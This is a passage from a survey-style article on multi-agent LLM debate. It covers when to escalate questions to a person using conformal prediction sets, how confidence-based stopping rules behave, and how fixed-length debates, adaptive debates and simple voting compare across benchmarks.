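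On another 117 questions, the debaters agreed at the start and were unanimously wrong at the end, bringing the number of unanimous wrong answers to 586. The method would have flagged 480 of these (81.9%) for a person, because the final set contained more than one option. It would also have flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 questions on which the debaters were unanimously right. About three in ten of the flagged unanimous answers were wrong, compared with one in seven of all unanimous answers.

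The method was much less selective in some domains than in others. In law it flagged 97.5% of the wrong consensuses, but also 95.9% of the right ones. In mathematics it flagged only 4 of the 35 wrong consensuses. The debaters were right on about 94% of the mathematics questions, so a set of plausible options that must contain the right answer 95% of the time rarely needs a second option. An operator who accepts a 5% error rate from debaters who are wrong 6% of the time will therefore let nearly all of their mistakes through.

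The method flagged 90.8% of wrong consensuses and 74.2% of right ones on LogiQA, and 87.3% of wrong consensuses and 61.6% of right ones on GPQA. In a further test on five domains, with Amazon Nova Pro replacing Qwen, the method flagged 77.4% of wrong consensuses.

### The accuracy gain comes from choosing which questions to answer

In use, the method would answer in the first round that leaves only one plausible option, and ask a person if no round does. The table compares this policy with stopping as soon as the debaters agree. Both accuracy columns count only answers given before the final round.

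| Questions | Sent to a person | Accuracy of automatic answers | Accuracy when stopping at consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.8% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| Physics | 12.8% | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Chemistry | 21.2% | 96.8% | 90.0% |
| Economics | 26.1% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Psychology | 45.9% | 94.7% | 83.7% |
| Engineering | 47.4% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| Health | 65.8% | 93.0% | 84.8% |
| Law | 93.8% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
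| GPQA | 64.8% | 91.7% | 75.3% |
| LogiQA | 74.3% | 89.2% | 75.6% |

In the eight MMLU-Pro domains, automatic answers were 90.0% to 96.8% accurate. The largest lead over consensus stopping, 22.1 points in law, is based on about 30 automatic answers, 27 of them correct.

Wang, Xie and colleagues state that this gain is a selection effect. The method doesn't improve anyone's reasoning. Suppose a debate gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the rule withholds 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 24 of the 80 right ones. The system then gets 56 of the remaining 60 right, an accuracy of 93%. A person has to answer the other 40, and must get more than 24 right for the whole system to beat the original 80.

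Applying this calculation to the published rates from the real test gives rough totals. Across the eight domains, the policy answered about 2,630 questions and got about 140 wrong. A majority vote after the last round would have answered all 4,158 and got about 650 wrong. The policy avoided roughly 500 wrong automatic answers by setting aside about 1,520 questions for a person. The debaters' majority would have been right on about two thirds of those, so a reviewer would have to be right more often than that on these questions to be worth consulting. The experiment had no human reviewers, so the accuracy of the complete system is unknown.

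The 81.9% figure describes the sets after the final round. The policy may already have answered some of those questions in an earlier round, when only one option was left, so the figure also can't be read as the share of errors that the policy prevents.

### A guarantee that covers a round chosen in advance

The 95% guarantee applies to any round the operator picks before the debate starts. When Wang, Xie and colleagues repeated the random split of questions 20 times, the sets contained the right answer 94.4% to 95.6% of the time on average in every domain and round.

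Stopping at the first round with a single option is different, because the contents of the sets determine which round counts, and a set that wrongly rules out the right answer can end the debate. Suppose that in each of four rounds, the set shrinks to a single wrong option on a different 5 of 100 questions. Each round alone is 95% reliable, but a rule that stops at the first single option gets all 20 of those questions wrong. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore claim no guarantee for their stopping policy and report only how it performed.

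A conservative repair uses the fact that the stopped set can miss the right answer only if the set misses it in at least one round. Writing Mₜ for a miss in round t,

P(miss when stopped) ≤ P(M₁) + P(M₂) + P(M₃) + P(M₄)

Allowing a 5% error rate in each of the four rounds only guarantees an overall error rate of at most 20%. Allowing 1.25% per round lowers that limit to 5%, whichever round the debate stops in. The operator then needs at least 79 labelled questions for each threshold, instead of 19, and has to accept larger sets of plausible options.

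Published results for an allowance of 1% per round, slightly stricter than 1.25%, suggest that an allowance this strict would greatly reduce how many questions the policy answers. At 1%, it would answer only about 22% of the MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 63% at 5%, and none of the law questions. In physics, the average set after the final round grew from 1.3 options at 5% to 8.3 at 1%. More debate often made the sets larger too, because the debaters became surer of their remaining mistakes. When they give the right answer almost no probability, the threshold has to fall almost to zero to include it, and most other options then qualify as well.

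Part of this loss is avoidable. Splitting the budget treats misses in different rounds as if they never overlapped, but a question that misleads the debaters in round 2 will often mislead them in round 3. *COINS* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loss by counting each labelled question against the budget only once. Suppose there are 399 labelled questions and one new one, and the 5% budget allows 20 exclusions in total, or five per round. If the same five questions score worst in every round, the simple split excludes only those five questions overall. COINS excludes them in round 1 and five others in round 2, which raises the threshold and removes more options. Its sets are never larger than those from the simple split, and the overall guarantee still holds at any stopping point.

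Li, Qiao and colleagues developed the method for problems such as diagnosing a skin disease before and after a biopsy. It requires that an excluded option never return. That would be a drawback in a debate where the right answer looks implausible at first and gains support later.

The 5% allowance covers all questions, including the escalated ones, so even a valid guarantee doesn't limit errors among the automatic answers to 5%. If a round leaves a single option on only 6% of questions, most of those automatic answers could be wrong without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also depends on new questions resembling the labelled ones.

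### Simpler thresholds did about as well

An operator could instead ask a person, without using the sets, whenever the average probability of the debaters' leading answer is too low or the probabilities are too spread out, as measured by entropy. Wang, Xie and colleagues compared these rules on the questions where the debaters ended in unanimous agreement.

| Escalate after the final round if | Wrong consensus flagged | Right consensus flagged |
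|---|---|---|
| The set has more than one option | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| The top probability is below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| The top probability is below a tuned threshold | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| The entropy is above a tuned threshold | 80.0% | 35.1% |

The sets flagged about 15 more wrong answers than the fixed threshold of 0.95, which needs no labelled questions, but also about 175 more right ones. In mathematics, however, the fixed threshold flagged 21 of the 35 wrong consensus answers, while the sets flagged only 4.

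The sets offer two things that the simpler rules lack: a guarantee for a fixed round and a shortlist for the reviewer. After the last round, the shortlist contained an average of 2.5 of the ten options in psychology, but 6.9 of ten in law and 3.0 of four on LogiQA, which would still leave a reviewer most of the work.

### Whether to ask now or debate first

The earlier formula for an ideal judge can include escalation as a third term. If the person is right with probability r and asking costs h, then

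V(p) = max{ max(p, 1 − p), E[V(p′)] − c, r − h }

Suppose that r is 0.95 and h is 0.20, so asking is worth 0.75. The judge is 70% sure, so answering now is worth 0.70. Another round would move the judge's confidence to 95% or 45% with equal chance, and would reduce the value of the outcome by 0.02. The judge would then answer at 95% and ask the person at 45%, so the round is worth the average of 0.95 and 0.75, minus 0.02, or 0.83. Without a person to ask, it would be worth only 0.73. Being able to ask a person can therefore make another round more attractive, since the judge needs the person only if its confidence falls.

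Conformal Social Choice does not take either cost as an input. It always runs all four rounds, or 12 model calls, before escalating. In law, it had found a single option for 1.5% of questions after round 1 and 6.2% after round 4, so nearly all of the later debate was wasted. In physics, the first exchange raised the share from 47.8% to 81.8%, and the last two rounds added only 5.4 points. An operator could use the labelled questions to find such patterns in advance, then send unresolved law questions to a person after round 1 and unresolved physics questions after one exchange.

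### When confidence rises without accuracy

All of these thresholds rely on debaters being less confident when they are wrong. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy motions among ten models. After each of three speeches, the debaters privately estimated their chance of winning. The two sides' chances should add up to 100%, so the average estimate should be 50%, but it was 72.9% after the first speech, 77.7% after the second and 83.3% after the third. In 61.7% of debates, both sides' final estimates were above 75%. When copies of one model debated each other and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate still rose to 57.1%.

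With debaters like these, a rule that stops at 80% confidence mostly just ends the debate after a certain number of rounds, because the average debater passes 80% in round 3 whether or not it is winning. However, the motions had no right answers, and a debater's confidence that it will win isn't the same as confidence in a fact.

Studies using questions with right answers found a related problem, as confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), debaters answering MMLU-Pro questions initially stated an average confidence of 99.5% when they were right and 97.2% when they were wrong. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that confidence in round 2 correlated at 0.69 with confidence in round 1, but at only 0.10 with being right. Answers given with 60–70% confidence were right 62.9% of the time, and those given with at least 90% confidence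 about 58% of the time, so a rule requiring 90% confidence would have selected slightly worse answers.

Debate can make confidence an even weaker sign that an answer is correct. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Qwen debaters on hard exam questions were 1.4 points more confident when right than when wrong, compared with 4.2 points for copies that revised their answers alone. The other two models also had smaller gaps after debate than after revising alone.

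Stopping on high confidence can also prevent corrections. *CRAwDAD* (2025), in which two models debate questions about cause and effect, reports 577 cases where the first speaker was wrong with more than 90% confidence and the debate later corrected the answer. A rule that accepted first answers above 90% confidence would have ended all 577 debates before the correction. The figure doesn't include cases where debate changed a right answer to a wrong one, so it doesn't show whether the rule would have lowered overall accuracy.

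People who judge debates give a more useful signal. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved the judges' Brier score (the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome) from 0.272 to 0.231. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the judges started slightly worse than that and ended slightly better. Consultancy worsened the score from 0.266 to 0.335.

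Carro and colleagues found a similar contrast between debate and consultancy. In debates, human judges' confidence rose from 58% to 68%, and their accuracy rose too. In consultancy, confidence rose more, from 57% to 73%, while accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. Discussing the case with other judges after a debate also made people more confident but not more accurate. Confidence after a debate was still informative, since keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%.

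Their model judges were instead often far too confident from the start, though their confidence stayed about level or fell during debates. When instructions had given Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief about the topic, only 8% of its verdicts after debate were right, yet its confidence averaged 80%.

Confidence has been more useful for deciding whether to start a debate. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) describes a system that classifies how the parts of an argument relate. Debating every case improved 249 predictions and worsened 236. Among the least certain predictions, debate improved 54 and worsened 41. Among the most certain, it changed 49, and 62% of those changes were for the worse. Debating only the least certain 14% of cases therefore avoided much of the harm.

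*Self-signals Driven Multi-LLM Debate for Efficient and Accurate Reasoning* (2025) similarly lets a debater leave after the first round if its confidence is high. Such rules can work even if the confidence is inflated. For example, the token-probability rule in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* assumes only that a model's accuracy never rises as its uncertainty rises. An operator can check that assumption on labelled answers before relying on it.

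Wang, Xie and colleagues set a new threshold for each round, which corrects for confidence that rises as the debate goes on. But it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the debaters give both the same probability. In law, the threshold fell from 2.0% in round 1 to 0.3% in round 4. By then, if one debater gave a rival option 2% and the others gave it nothing, the average of 0.7% was enough to keep that option in the set of plausible answers. The debaters' overconfidence therefore caused few wrong automatic answers in law, but it meant a person had to answer nearly every question.

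## Fixed short debates and no debate as the alternatives

Conformal Social Choice ran nearly every law debate for all four rounds and then passed the question to a person. Most adaptive checks add overhead, whether judge calls, labelled questions or extra rounds to confirm that an answer has settled. An operator can avoid this overhead by fixing a small number of rounds in advance, or by skipping the debate and keeping the first answers.

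### Three rounds or fourteen

*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, by Boxuan Wang, Zhuoyun Li and colleagues (September 2026), compares fixed and adaptive debate lengths. Eight copies of GPT-4o-mini answered independently in round 1. In each later round, every debater revised its answer after reading the latest responses of two randomly chosen peers. A full debate lasted 14 rounds, and the majority answer was the verdict.

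The simpler adaptive rule, majority-stability stopping, ends the debate once the majority answer has stayed the same from one round to the next twice in a row. Uncertainty-gated stopping also requires this score to be below one third both times:

U = H/(2 log n) + d/2

Here H is the entropy of the answers, n is the number of debaters, and d is the share of debaters who have just changed their answer. With eight debaters, a 5–3 split passes if at most two have just changed their answers.

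The table gives averages over five benchmarks. The round counts for the adaptive rules are estimates from their token use.

| Length of debate | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at round 3 | 77.33% | 12,400 | 3 |
| Majority-stability stopping | 76.13% | 13,800 | about 3.4 |
| Uncertainty-gated stopping | 77.20% | 18,600 | about 4.5 |
| Full length | 76.87% | 57,400 | 14 |

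The adaptive rules save 76% and 68% of the tokens used by the full 14 rounds, while the fixed cutoff saves 78%. Neither rule could have saved more than that, because both need two unchanged steps and so can't stop before round 3. Even if all eight debaters give the same right answer in round 1, the debate runs for two more rounds, or 16 more calls. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, uncertainty gating ran for about six rounds on average and used twice as many tokens as the fixed cutoff, for a gain of 0.7 points.

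The accuracy differences are too small to rank the four policies. Wang, Li and colleagues don't state how many questions they used. They describe five runs, but most of their scores and standard deviations match what three runs on 50 questions per benchmark would produce. If so, each average would come from 750 answers to 250 questions, and the fixed cutoff would have beaten full-length debate by about four answers, majority stability by nine and uncertainty gating by one. The scores also vary a good deal between runs. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 43.3% at round 3 in one set of debates and 48.7% in another.

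Round 3's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of rounds 2, 4 and 5. In Morandi's experiment, a three-call vote with no exchange matched five rounds of debate.

### A model that needed longer

Wang, Li and colleagues also cut full-length debates at round 3 for four models on three benchmarks. The shorter debate scored higher in eight of the twelve comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in three. The only large drop was for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, where accuracy fell from 96.00% at full length to 91.33% at round 3.

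Both verdicts came from the same debates, so the later rounds must have fixed more wrong verdicts than they introduced. If there were 150 answers, the net gain was seven correct verdicts. Two other full-length versions, with different ways of choosing peers, scored 96.7% and 97.3%, so the gain is probably real, at least on these questions.

An adaptive rule should catch this kind of case, but Wang, Li and colleagues tested their adaptive rules only with GPT-4o-mini. Majority stability would have missed any debate in which the same wrong answer led for the first three rounds.

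### Deciding before anyone debates

A system that checks before the first exchange can skip the debate entirely. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called DOWN in which one model answers first. DOWN averages the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its response and accepts the answer if the average is above a threshold. Otherwise, two more debaters answer, and all three revise after seeing one another's answers and confidence scores. This takes six model calls, compared with one when the debate is skipped.

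On MUSR, a set of reasoning puzzles about stories, DOWN averaged about 1.4 calls per question and, with four of the five models, beat a system that always debates. On StrategyQA, it averaged 2.3 calls and beat that system with three of the five models, but lost by more than two points with the other two.

Some of the gains over a single model can't have come from debate. With Llama-3.3-70B on StrategyQA, DOWN averaged 1.07 calls per question, which means it debated about three of the 229 questions. Yet it got five more right than the same model reasoning step by step, so the prompt or some other difference must explain at least part of that gain. With Llama-3.1-8B, never debating and always debating each got 162 questions right, and DOWN got 163.

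*iMAD* argues that confidence is a poor guide to when debate will help. In its tests, wrong answers often received high confidence, sometimes higher than right ones. It also criticizes DOWN for needing labelled questions from the task to set its threshold.

Fan and colleagues' own system prompts one model to answer, argue for a plausible alternative, and rate its confidence in each. A program extracts 41 features from the text, including hedging words, contrasts, readability and counts of parts of speech. A small neural network turns these into a score, and a debate starts if the score is below 0.7. They trained the network on two datasets and tested it on six others, using Gemini 2.0 Flash for the debaters. The last three columns below are shares of all questions.

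| Benchmark | One model | Always debate | iMAD | Questions debated | Premature verdicts | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 13.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 7.5% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| GSM8K | 71.3% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 21.9% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| OKVQA | 88.3% | 89.8% | 90.3% | 4.4% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| VQA-v2 | 77.5% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
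| ScienceQA | 86.0% | 89.4% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

iMAD used 57–70% fewer tokens than always debating, and was at least as accurate on every benchmark except MMLU. DOWN, with its threshold set at 0.8, used slightly fewer tokens than iMAD but was less accurate on all six benchmarks, and on OKVQA it did slightly worse than a single model.

Skipping debates also protected right answers. On GSM8K, always debating corrected 19.1% of the answers but turned 14.0% from right to wrong. iMAD kept most of the corrections and avoided most of the new errors. However, Gemini's 71.3% accuracy without debate is suspiciously low, since the small Qwen-2.5-7B scored 90.2% alone in Hu and colleagues' tests. The 512-token limit may have cut off some of Gemini's solutions, and a cut-off solution would be easier to detect than a mistake in reasoning.

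On MMLU, iMAD missed about half of the errors that debate would have corrected. Fan and colleagues explain that wrong answers to short factual questions often sound fluent and contain few signs of hesitation. The training labels may also contribute, because they record whether the first answer was right but not whether debate corrected it, so the network cannot directly learn which mistakes debate can fix.

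Neither experiment is a fair test of voting, because both use a sampling temperature of zero, at least by default, which makes repeated answers from one model nearly identical. *ARMOR-MAD* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) instead uses different models and checks whether their independent first answers agree. This requires more than one model call, but a disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong.

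*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* gives a lower bound on how much accuracy a check of this kind gains over a single model. The bound is uρδ, where u is the share of questions on which the first model is uncertain, ρ is the chance that a consulted peer has the right idea, and δ is the resulting rise in accuracy. If u is 30%, ρ is 50% and δ is 20 percentage points, the gain is at least 3 points. But the proof assumes that debate does no harm on average when no peer has the right idea, and Fan and colleagues' GSM8K results show how much harm an exchange can do.

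### Why exchange may add nothing to a vote

Choi and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case for voting without a debate. In their model, each debater adds one to an answer's weight for every response that gives that answer, including its own, and then chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight.

Let A be the debater's total weight and p the share of it on the right answer. If all n debaters start with the same weights and see every response, an average of np responses will be right. The expected share after the exchange is therefore

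E[p′] = (pA + np)/(A + n) = p

The sequence is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value.

A majority vote can still lose accuracy even when debate makes the average debater neither better nor worse. Suppose five debaters each have a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. Their majority is right 68.3% of the time before any exchange and 66.7% after one. The exchange shifts all five in the same random direction, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

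The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, with five debaters who all read one another's responses.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two exchanges | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five | 70.5% | 67.6% |

With Qwen, debate trails the first vote after two exchanges entirely because of a set of 100 arithmetic questions, on which the first vote scored 99% and debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, debate was ahead by about 0.2 points after two exchanges. With Llama, the first vote still leads by 2.5 points when the arithmetic questions are excluded.

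The arithmetic results also fit the theory poorly. Choi and colleagues cite nearly flat accuracy from round to round as evidence for a martingale, but their published series seems to start after the first exchange. A single Qwen model was right 81.4% of the time, while the first figure in the series is 54.0%. A martingale would not produce such a drop. The prompt asking debaters to revise their answers may have caused it, or the debaters may have misled one another.

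Whether debate or the vote scores higher can depend on how a program extracts the answers. On GSM8K, debate beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0% with an extraction method from earlier work, but the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7% with Choi and colleagues' own method.

They also tried to bias debate towards the truth. The Qwen average rose to about 82% when every debater kept the right answer once it had found it, but this method requires knowing the right answer. A practical version gave each debater a 30% chance of adopting the previous majority's answer. It reached 76.3% after two exchanges, slightly below the original vote.

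### A judge may learn what the debaters do not

Choi and colleagues' theorem is about a debater's belief in the right answer, and its debaters ignore arguments. A calibrated judge's belief, by contrast, tends to rise if the arguments are informative.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) models a judge that starts with some log-odds that an answer is true. Each message adds its log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the message's probability if the answer is true divided by its probability if the answer is false. A transcript helps only if it contains information the judge didn't already have. Debaters rewarded for winning may send messages that are equally likely whichever side is right, and so don't change the judge's log-odds. Debaters rewarded for agreeing may drop the disagreement that would have changed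 the verdict.

Chen and colleagues therefore tell debaters to add missing evidence, admit correct points and check their own claims. They derive that this collaborative format is at least as good as seeking consensus, which is at least as good as competing. Part of this ranking comes from their definitions, because they judge competition by its worst possible equilibrium and the other two formats by their best.

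Their experiments, which paired different models to find errors in GPT-4's responses, give the ranking better support. Perfectly combining each pair's judgments would have removed 18–77% of the better model's mistakes. Of the debate formats in the main comparison, only the collaborative one beat the stronger single model on average. The competitive format lost 14 to 45 points on four of the six pairs, on a score that gives extra weight to finding every error.

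### When exchange does help

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, reply to the martingale argument by separating two requirements: a debater has to propose the right answer, and the final decision has to select it when the majority is wrong. They write the gain over a vote on the first answers as

gain = hr + mi − vl

Here h is the share of questions on which the majority starts out wrong but at least one debater has the right answer, and r is the fraction of these that debate corrects. On a share m, no debater starts with the right answer, and debate finds it on a fraction i of these. The majority starts out right on a share v, and debate makes the verdict wrong on a fraction l of these. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 first verdicts were right, and round 2 corrected six wrong verdicts and overturned four right ones. Suppose a minority had the right answer on ten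 of the 20 failures, and debate corrected five of those and one of the other ten. The gain is then 0.05 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

If all the debaters give the same first answer, debate can help only by producing an answer that none of them proposed. It is therefore reasonable to stop before any exchange.

With Qwen3-4B, ordinary debate averaged 74.79% accuracy, compared with 71.58% for a vote among 20 samples using the same amount of computation. Most of the lead comes from one set of 60 moral questions, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Without that set, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. The older Qwen2.5-3B gained little from debate, so whether debate improves accuracy seems to depend on the model.

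Other replies to the theorem change one of its assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that choosing diverse first answers raises the starting chance of success but doesn't change what happens afterwards. Weighting answers by confidence, however, creates an upward drift in that chance if confidence is higher for right answers. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the drift comes from training debaters so that their private assessment of what they read favours the truth.

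*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no finite list of answers to count, so the martingale result may not apply. Debate could therefore improve creative writing, but it isn't guaranteed to. Choi and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses instead of counting identical ones, and in a small test on news summaries they found almost no change in quality over three rounds.

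### Where an adaptive check can still win

An adaptive check helps most when question difficulty varies widely. Suppose that 80% of questions are settled after round 1 and the rest need five rounds. A fixed-length debate would need five rounds to get them all right. A check that stopped each debate as soon as it was settled would average 1.8 rounds. One that waits for two unchanged rounds would average 3.8, because it would stop at round 3 on the easy questions and round 7 on the hard ones. It would also stop too early on any hard question where a wrong answer stayed the same for the first three rounds.

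The case is also stronger when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, for example, judges could see new quotations from the hidden story in each round. Even then, the debate doesn't always need to be long, since an opening assessment alone helped some weaker judges of code.

Extra rounds can be worth running when errors have serious consequences, but only if the rounds improve accuracy. With GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the eleven extra rounds used about 31,000 tokens per question and raised accuracy by 4.67 points, or roughly 670,000 tokens for each additional right answer. That many tokens may be worth using for a medical or legal decision but not for school arithmetic. A check that ran the extra rounds only on questions likely to benefit would use fewer tokens for each additional right answer. With GPT-4o-mini, the extra rounds did not raise average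 accuracy, so even very serious consequences of error would not justify running them on every question.
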